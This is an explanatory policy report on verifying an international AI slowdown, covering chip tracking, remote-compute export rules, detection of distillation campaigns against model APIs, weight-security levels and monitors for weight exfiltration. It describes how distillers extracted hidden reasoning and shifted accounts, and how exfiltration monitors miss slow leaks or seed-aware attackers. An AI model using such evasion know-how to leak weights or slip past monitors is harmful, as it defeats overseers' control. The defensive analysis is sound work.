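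Re-running also can't reveal work that the owner left out of the declaration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world to provide raw evidence of what they were used for. A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from data, which lets an inspector check later whether the owner has handed over the same data. The amount of traffic alone would reveal little about distillation, because the 6.4 billion tokens in the earlier distillation example are only about 26 gigabytes of text, less than many phones can store. This monitoring doesn't cover undeclared chips.

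### Devices inside and beside the chip

Some recent chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can produce a signed statement of which program and model the chip is running. Nvidia offers this on its H100 and B200 chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon don't provide it through their AI services, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents any such option. It attributes this to the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that they could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. The verifier would still have to trust the chip's maker, which is a serious problem if Chinese inspectors must rely on an American company's chips, or the reverse.

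A separate device could be more acceptable if both governments helped design it. One proposal, FlexHEG, puts an extra processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that it could count the FLOP in a training run, record which data the run used, and prove that certain operations did not happen. In other proposals, a large training run could start only after every party had signed a cryptographic approval. A verifier would then have much less to detect after the fact, but somebody would have to build these devices and install them on millions of chips.

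### What distillation and reinforcement learning change

Many of these methods are designed to detect training, but distillation also relies on inference by the teacher model, which looks the same on a power meter as serving any other customer. Reinforcement learning is largely inference too, because the model makes many attempts at each task. A monitor might correctly classify most of a reinforcement-learning run as inference and still not show whether the agreement allowed the run.

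This weakens building-level meters most. They work by detecting one dominant training run with a regular rhythm, but Kimpson and colleagues' simulated data centre always had several smaller training and fine-tuning runs in the background, even when it was obeying the rules, so a small distillation run would look like part of that background. Meters on individual chips should do better, because any change to a model's weights still requires some training, and Kimpson's monitor caught very short periods of it. But the permitted work in his test included no training. If an agreement allowed some post-training, the monitor would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden training, which he didn't test.

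Re-running declared work becomes more valuable, because inspectors can see what the inference was for. A sample of customers' questions looks different from thousands of practice problems with automatic scoring. Inspectors could also ask where the answers went and check whether the company used them to train another model. They would have to read some private data, so companies and their customers would probably resist this more than a power meter.

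### Rented computing abroad

A register of chips lists who owns them, but the user may be a customer renting them from another country. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips in the mid-2020s, but many believed they could rent them abroad. In 2023 the United States barred exports of such chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not make clear whether the ban covered renting out their computing power. Data centres in neighbouring countries grew to meet the demand for rented chips.

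A new American rule on rented computing came into force on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. MIRI's figures imply a score of 15,840 for an H100, so the limit is about 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule counts linked data centres that share work as one.

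Suppliers must find out whether a data centre properly checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre won't provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier knows about a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also applies to a middleman that trains models for a Chinese company. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

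Some of the reporting required by the new US rule resembles what an international chip register would need. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies there if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports must list the buyer, the destination, any further users, and the number and performance of the chips. Malaysia's trade minister also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A slowdown agreement would need a way to share such information with China, whose foreign ministry has accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" with the new rule.

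The limit suits large training runs better than copying. A customer with 760 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days at full speed, and a small distillation run needs far fewer chips. Renting does help a verifier, because the data centre's owner knows how many chips each customer uses and when. An owner who might lose access to new chips has good reason to share that information.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale doubts that the Commerce Department has the legal power to impose all of it, because the department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing power. The department had also supported a bill to give it that power. The House passed the bill in January, but it has not become law.

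Enforcement has been slow too. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, but American agencies were still investigating in November 2026. The investigation had by then lasted about two years, several times the diffusion lag. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that advanced Nvidia chips were also found recently in a data centre used by China Telecom.

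### How soon each check could start

Several of these checks require permission but no new technology. The draft treaty gives the 120 days for registration, and *Beyond Training* gives the two to three years for reports generated by the chips themselves. The other times below are rough estimates.

| Check | Earliest start | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite search for large sites | Now | Small sites don't stand out |
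| Production and sales records | Weeks | Chipmakers and governments must share them |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Weeks | Host states must admit inspectors |
| Full registration of clusters | 120 days | Some owners are unknown |
| Power meters on buildings | Months | Nobody has tested the method in a real data centre |
| Re-running samples of inference | Months | Auditors need weights and private inputs |
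| Signed statements from existing chips | 2–3 years | AI companies must build the service |
| Added processors and proofs of training | Several years | The technology is unfinished |

Meters could eventually cut detection time for declared chips from months to hours or less, but a small cluster of undeclared chips may never be found. The most urgent step is therefore to start tracking chips as they leave the factory. The United States and the countries that host the main factories could do this before any agreement with China, which would leave inspectors fewer chips to search for later.

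## Detecting distillation through paid access

A small distillation run may not show up on a chip register or a power meter. But before the run starts, the distiller must send a large number of questions to someone else's model. Businesses usually do this through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets one program use another. The provider (the company that runs the model) handles every question and answer, so it could notice someone collecting training data.

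### What a provider can see

CNAS sorts the evidence into four kinds of signal. Prompt signals come from what the customer asks and what the model answers. Someone building a training set might ask for thousands of worked solutions, or have the model grade another model's attempts. Identity signals include the account's name, age and payment method. Network signals show where a request comes from and whether that location matches the account's address. Behavioural signals build up over time, for example when many accounts use the same template or all switch to a new model as soon as it comes out.

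A single request rarely reveals a distillation campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that any customer might send, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill.

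Even the volume from each account can look ordinary. In a campaign against OpenAI in July 2026, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests over two days, or fewer than four each, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. The largest campaign in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. A busy software company might also send that campaign's daily average of roughly 850 per account. A provider has to work out which accounts belong together before it can infer much from request volume.

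A provider looking for distillation cannot search only for dangerous subjects. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help the student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on ordinary programming help may learn skills that also work for attacks.

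### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Almost everything known about these campaigns comes from the companies that say they were the targets. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence. It compared network addresses, the technical data attached to requests and the servers involved, and in some cases other companies had seen the same operators. The request data led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans. An investigator would want this sort of evidence, but Anthropic described it without releasing the logs, so outsiders can't test the conclusion.

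In June, Anthropic told American senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used nearly 25,000 accounts to carry out nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The September report named seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

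| Company | Period counted | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total was a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's.

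Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba shouldn't be added either. Both periods include May and at least part of June, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 151 million includes exchanges it had already reported. The exchanges it counted between April and July therefore total 151 million to 180 million.

OpenAI was more cautious about attribution. It linked a core cluster of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot but said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to one group.

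The companies have disclosed much more about the size of the campaigns than about how long detection took. OpenAI gives the clearest dates: the activity began at a low volume on 1 July, jumped on 24 July, and ended by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted it. This was four weeks after the activity began and four days after the jump. Anthropic caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training, but the campaign still collected 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

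Alibaba's campaign apparently continued after Anthropic identified it, since the accusation dates from June and the September count runs to July. Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic had detected the campaign, but its response was too slow for the time margin.

### Hiding the reasoning and blocking requests

The defences that companies introduced in the autumn of 2026 mainly protect a model's reasoning. Before answering a hard question, a current model writes out its reasoning, which shows how it broke the problem down and corrected its mistakes. A student model can learn more from this reasoning than from the answer alone. Anthropic and OpenAI show customers a summary and encrypt the full version.

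The customer's software receives the encrypted reasoning and sends it back with each later request, so the provider does not have to store it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Distillers sometimes got a model to reproduce hidden reasoning in readable form without breaking the encryption. Independent researchers did the same with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. After the companies acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer make the attacks work. Their work is one of the few outside checks on any of these defences.

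Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one of the fixes. The company's API now checks that encrypted reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they have changed. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every API account. On four other models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August, the group in which Anthropic sees the most abuse. Legitimate developers may have to rewrite software that shortens or edits long conversations.

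Anthropic also uses classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise particular kinds of request. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, along with usage caps, account bans and charges for blocked queries. According to a passage from Anthropic quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, when the classifiers flag a request to the Fable model as distillation, a weaker model answers it and the customer is told.

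Anthropic puts the false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Whether that is low enough depends on how common distillation is. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, 1% of them from distillers, and its classifier catches 90% of the distillers' requests but also flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would raise 90,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones. If only one request in 10,000 came from a distiller, it would raise 900 correct alarms and almost 10,000 false ones. Blocking a request on such evidence may be reasonable, but accusing a foreign company would require more, such as shared payment methods or matching behaviour across accounts.

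OpenAI and Anthropic both ban accounts in large numbers. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic has sometimes banned accounts less than two hours after an operation began.

### How much the defences achieve

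Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90–99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens.

OpenAI simulated attacks by having six AI models target its systems and adapt to the defences they met. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

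Both results come from the companies' own measurements. Anthropic measured real campaigns, but it can count only the extraction it recognises, so its defences would look better than they are if distillers used a method it had not discovered. OpenAI knew about every attack in its test, but real distillers may try methods that the test attackers did not. As KultureGeek points out, a fall in extraction on Anthropic's platform also doesn't rule out distillers using other providers.

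A 90% or even 99% reduction may still leave a large campaign with plenty of data. On the assumption Interconnects used, the February campaigns averaged perhaps 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. A 99% cut would leave 15 to 38 billion, which is more than the 6.4 billion Epoch AI estimates for all of the fine-tuning data behind DeepSeek's R1 model. A campaign the size of MiniMax's, with perhaps 100 billion tokens, would keep 10 billion after a 90% cut but only 1 billion after a 99% cut. These estimates are rough because Anthropic's percentage covers only reasoning, and exchanges also contain other text.

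The new defences still let users see much of what a model produces. OpenAI says users normally see final answers, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools. A programming agent has to give customers the code it writes, and they can usually also see the commands it runs and their results. No provider can hide these and still sell a useful agent.

OpenAI tested how much a model's hidden reasoning helps someone distill it. It trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive security. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what a normal user sees. After the first round of training, the copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better. After further reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only when both copies could use the largest amount of computing tested, and with less computing the other copy did better.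 OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the spread of hacking skills. The result also suggests that a distiller with chips for further training can make up for much of what the provider hides.

Other uses of a teacher model don't require its hidden reasoning. Distillers can have the teacher clean their data or grade their own model's answers. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude for grading in the February campaign. A grade may be only a few words long, so the number of tokens a company loses is a poor measure of this kind of help.

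Keeping a model off general sale seems to protect it better from distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use.

### Where providers lose sight of the customer

A developer that sells access directly sees all four kinds of signal, but much of the traffic reaches its models through other companies. The table, based mainly on CNAS, shows who sees which signals.

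| How the data reaches the distiller | What the model's developer sees | Who else may know the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | All four kinds of signal | Nobody else is needed |
| Through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft | Little or nothing | The cloud company |
| Through a routing service, which gives customers one connection to many models | Prompts sent under the routing service's name | The routing service |
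| Through an unauthorised reseller | Prompts mixed with those of unrelated customers | Perhaps the reseller, which profits from hiding it |
| As transcripts bought from a vendor | Ordinary requests from the original users | The vendor |

Distillation can be harder to detect when customers use a model through a cloud company, because cloud companies promise privacy. Amazon guarantees that it does not share customers' inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it offers. Businesses that send confidential documents to a model have good reason to want this guarantee, but it may keep the model's developer from seeing a distillation campaign. Amazon could look for campaigns itself, although its business depends less than the developer's on any one model staying ahead. Technical controls can solve part of the problem. Anthropic's check on encrypted reasoning also applies on the Amazon, Google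 and Microsoft clouds, and it doesn't require anyone at Anthropic to read what a customer wrote. OpenAI was still working to give its models the same protection on partners' platforms when it disclosed the July campaign.

Distillation from purchased transcripts is harder to detect. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Those people were ordinary users, so their requests would not have looked like distillation, and a verifier would have to find the sale instead.

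Distillers can also split a campaign among several providers. Someone might query the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and each company would see only some of the queries. Strong defences at one company can push distillers towards another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model.

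Monitoring paid access does not cover open-weight models, because a distiller can download one and query it on private machines. Others can also distill from a distilled model, so the original provider may have only one chance to detect the copying.

### The dispute over distillation

Chinese officials defend distillation as standard practice, and the accusing companies accept the technique itself. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The companies object to copying without permission, and to the false identities and stolen credentials that they say Chinese companies used. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer has no permitted way to distil it.

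Of the accused companies, Alibaba had no comment on the June letter, Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October, and Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

The accusers have a financial interest in being believed. When Anthropic accused Alibaba, investors had just valued it at $965 billion and it was preparing to go public. The Next Web notes that cheap imitations from China were a material risk to that plan. Anthropic also wants tighter chip controls and has cited distillation as an argument for them. But blocking these customers costs Anthropic money, and it says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. These interests are a good reason for someone else to check the figures, though they don't make the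 figures false.

DeepSeek roughly tripled a small model's score on a mathematics test by training it on 800,000 examples, which is good evidence that distillation can work. It is weaker evidence of how much distillation through paid access contributes, because DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could use reasoning that American companies now hide. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, collecting 800,000 exchanges would take about six and a half hours. One training example may need many exchanges, so it could take much longer, but a provider that takes weeks to react would still be too late.

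Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who writes Interconnects, calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". If a developer has no process for training some skill, it can gain a great deal from quickly distilling a leader's data, but it gains much less for other skills. He thinks most distillation is fairly benign and involves developers using a model to process and refine data they already have.

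CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to invest so much in distillation if it didn't help them. Their investment is reasonable evidence that they expect to benefit, but it doesn't show how much. To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS expects this to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outside analyst has the data. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models do comparatively well at programming and science, but that may be because those skills are easier to distil or because Chinese developers put more effort into them.

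### From company monitoring to verification

An agreement would first need a neutral definition of prohibited distillation. CNAS counts distillation as adversarial only when someone uses American systems without authorisation to build models for a foreign adversary. That definition excludes an American start-up that copies Claude for its own use and an American company that copies a Chinese model. China is unlikely to sign a treaty on those terms. A rule against any unreported large-scale distillation of a frontier model would treat both countries alike.

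Providers would then have to share indicators, the technical traces that link one campaign's accounts. OpenAI already sends some to other providers, the Frontier Model Forum and the US government. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. If two companies submitted matching hashes, they would know that the same campaign had reached both, without showing each other any customer's text. An ordinary hash changes completely when one character changes, so the companies would need to hash whatever the variations of a text have in common. They would also need clearer law, because American rules on competition and the privacy of stored communications make them hesitate to share. CNAS designed the database for American companies, with help from the National Security Agency. A treaty body would have to include Chinese providers and put somebody neutral in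 charge of the data.

Identity checks triggered by how much each account uses would miss too much. Someone who spread 6.4 billion tokens over 3,500 accounts would need only about 1.8 million from each, or roughly 70 to 180 exchanges at the earlier rate. A threshold that low would require checks on a great many ordinary customers. A more practical rule would make resellers, routing services and cloud companies record who their customers are and who owns them, and give the treaty body access to those records when several accounts appear to be linked. Anthropic already requires proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or use from a country it doesn't serve.

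Auditors could settle several of the open questions from the logs, including whether Anthropic counted the same Alibaba exchanges twice and whether extraction fell by 90% or more. They could also run their own test campaigns, with the provider's agreement but without warning the staff who look for distillers. If the provider caught all of 60 randomly chosen tests, the auditors could be about 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of similar campaigns. Real distillers may behave differently, so the auditors would need to update the tests regularly. The provider would also have to keep its logs long enough for an audit, but some customers want it to keep no records.

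Both governments would need access to this evidence but would have reason to worry about what it reveals. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. It says these requests included surveillance data from a user it considers likely to be linked to the Chinese military, and live passwords for a Russian government database. Chinese officials would not want American inspectors to read such records, and American companies would object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors reading their customers' requests. The two sides could start with hashes and totals. If those pointed to a distillation campaign, a small joint team could read the text itself in a secure room.

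A provider's logs can show that someone collected a model's answers, but usually not how they were used. To prove that a particular company trained on them, a verifier would need evidence from that company's records or from tests on the model it produced.

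## Guarding weights and tracing the origin of new models

A stolen copy of a model's weights could be running within days, so preventing theft helps a verifier far more than discovering it later. A pause also makes theft more attractive, because a stolen model stays at the frontier if nobody may train a better one. Normally it would fall behind within a year or so as developers produced better models.

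### Security levels for weights

Later work has adopted the vocabulary of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. According to Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and estimates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The report also defines five security levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises roughly as follows.

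| Level | Whom the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those hackers |

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that which security levels the leading companies have reached is not public, and gives a personal estimate instead. The speaker also says that some weights are still on researchers' own computers, although companies increasingly keep them inside data centres. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, designed their method mainly to help a developer move from SL3 to SL4. That suggests they consider SL3 a realistic starting point, but it doesn't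 show that any company has reached it.

SL5 is further off. The first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. Until companies meet that standard, a verifier should assume that a determined state could steal any model.

An agreement could require a minimum level of security for model weights, since the United States and China would both lose if a third party stole a frontier model. But each might still hope to steal from the other, and inspectors would learn the weaknesses in any company's defences they checked.

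Protecting the weights perfectly would still leave the research behind them exposed to theft. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways to steal this know-how, which is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

### Limiting what leaves a data centre

Weights take up a lot of space, which gives the defender an advantage. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). If no more than 10 GB of unexplained data can leave the data centre each day, copying the whole model out would take at least 100 days.

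Developers can often store weights more compactly than this. Nvidia describes Kimi K3's weights as using a 4-bit format, or half a byte each. A trillion-parameter model in that format would fill 0.5 TB, which a thief could copy out in 50 days. To make the theft last seven months, the average Chinese lag, the data centre would have to cut the limit to about 2.4 GB a day. The limit also has to cover all of a company's servers together, or the total copied out could be much larger than any one server's records show.

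Such a limit does not prevent distillation. At about four bytes per token, the 400 billion tokens at the top of Interconnects' estimate come to 1.6 TB of text, more than the whole trillion-parameter model. Spread over three months, that is about 18 GB a day. For a provider that sends out 1,000 GB of answers a day, this would be less than 2% of normal traffic, all of it ordinary service to paying customers.

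### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Customers' answers have to leave the data centre, so someone who controlled a server could try to hide pieces of the weights in them. Rinberg and colleagues developed a check that uses the way a model picks its words. The model gives every possible next token a score. In one common method, the computer then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a formula, and anyone who knows its starting value, called the seed, can reproduce them. These figures are invented:

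| Next word | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| big | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| huge | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

An honest server must answer "big". A second, trusted computer with the same model and seed can check this by repeating the calculation and comparing its result with the answer the customer received. If the customer received "large", either someone has tampered with the server or a rounding error has changed the order of the totals. Rounding errors are small, so they could plausibly explain the different answer when the two highest totals are almost equal, but not when those totals are 0.5 apart.

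Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it cut the information an attacker could send out unnoticed by more than 99.5%, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They point out that a model that takes months or years to steal may no longer be valuable by the end. During a pause the model would keep its value, so a 200-day delay might not be enough.

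False alarms were the main practical problem. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatched token, depending on the model. They applied the earlier method with a rule that Rinberg and colleagues had not specified, in which a single token classed as dangerous triggers the alarm. With this rule, the method raised a false alarm in at least 98% of simulated honest sequences of 250 answers.

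Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead combine weak evidence from many answers. Their monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1. Suppose that at most 10% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. At the monitor's most sensitive setting, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the total by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. For an honest server, the average factor is then

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

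so the total has no tendency to rise. The alarm goes off at 200. A theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that honest traffic has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever reaching that total, however long the monitoring lasts. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they have underestimated how often honest mismatches occur, which brings the overall risk of a false alarm to 1%. The guarantee holds only while the customers' questions and the server's software remain similar to those used to set up the monitor.

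The new monitor raised no false alarms in the tests. When the attacker didn't know the seeds, it detected every simulated leak, typically after 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seeds could leak more discreetly. In 12 such tests, the monitor caught every leak in three tests, some in three and none in six.

The monitor missed only slow leaks. At 0.03 bits per token, a rate that escaped detection on one model, leaking 1 TB would take about 270 trillion tokens. A service that sent out 1,000 GB of text a day would need roughly three years to produce that many, which would give the monitor far more than 250 answers to examine. The method therefore protects whole models much better than small secrets such as passwords, which could still leak.

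For an agreement, it also matters who runs the trusted computer. If the company runs it, the check protects the company from thieves, but a verifier who suspects the company of passing its weights to its own government would need some control over the computer too.

### Models that anyone can already download

No one can take back published weights, so a slowdown has to begin with a list of the models already public. The list should include each model's release date, its exact files, the chips needed to run it and its capability test results. The verifier should also keep a complete copy of each model's weights to compare with new models when testing their origin.

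Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both released in the summer of 2026, show how hard it is to keep such a list accurate. On the Kimi website, Moonshot says K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the planned release of K3's weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven.

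In a second test, ExploitBench, a model must write working attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets the attacker run any program. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network if someone gave it a way in, though nobody was defending their simulated network. Governments therefore had a fair idea of K3's hacking ability before its planned release.

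GLM-5.3 was a different case. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 2 October Japan's AI Safety Institute, having tested the older GLM-5.2, reported that advanced attack-writing skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. Four weeks later it published results for GLM-5.3 that were hard to square with that conclusion. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures for ExploitBench:

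| Model | Average score, out of 16 | Flaws on which it reached the top level | Flaws on which it reached one of the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 of 41 | 19 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 of 41 | 5 of 41 |

The Japanese institute nearly missed this. In its first attempt, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61, well below GLM-5.2. According to the logs, the model had submitted nothing to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the testers changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the test, the score rose to 8.34. Anyone who had put 0.61 on an official list would have badly underestimated a model that was already public.

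In September CAISI also judged that GLM-5.3 could fully automate attacks at a level similar to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Kimi K3 produced none. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in making open ones look dangerous, but its result agrees with CAISI's. Z.ai itself reported a clearer gap on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

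A list of public models also has to allow for what people can turn them into. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained its hacking skills from more post-training. If so, anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June and knew how to train it further could have more than doubled its score. Moonshot did something similar in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026) describes as a post-trained version of K3 in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. He expected it to become the best open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights, which it had promised to do on 4 November.

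The verifier should test what each public model can do after a reasonable amount of extra training. It should also ignore the developer's safeguards, because users who run a model on their own machines can get around them, as CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

### What a hosting site can report

Most people download open models from a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Hugging Face's page for *GLM-5.3* shows the publisher, the licence, and the files and their versions. A verifier can use such a page to establish what the developer published and when.

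The site has much less information about who has the model. A publisher can restrict access. On a demonstration page called *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, visitors must log in, read the conditions and wait for someone to approve their request, which would give a verifier a list of the approved accounts. The same page says that Hugging Face does not track downloads for that model. Where a site does count downloads, the total isn't the number of holders, because a company can download a model once and copy it to thousands of machines, and an automated program may download the same files every day.

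Hosting sites could do more to stop a forbidden release than to trace an old one. A site could hold back large new uploads until the verifier had tested them, although a determined developer could publish somewhere else.

### Whether declared resources explain a new model

If a surprisingly capable model appears during a slowdown, the verifier can first ask whether the developer's declared chips and training runs could have produced it. Past models show what benchmark score to expect from a given amount of computing, and how much that score varies among honest developers.

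Suppose the expected score is 150, the standard deviation among honest developers is 4 points, and the new model scores 160. If scores follow a normal curve, an honest developer would score at least this high about 0.6% of the time. A verifier who examined 200 models a year would therefore expect about one honest model to do so. Real breakthroughs make such cases more common than the curve implies. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, so a developer with a similar discovery would look as though it had concealed six-sevenths of its computing. A high score is a good reason to ask for training records, but it is not enough to support an accusation.

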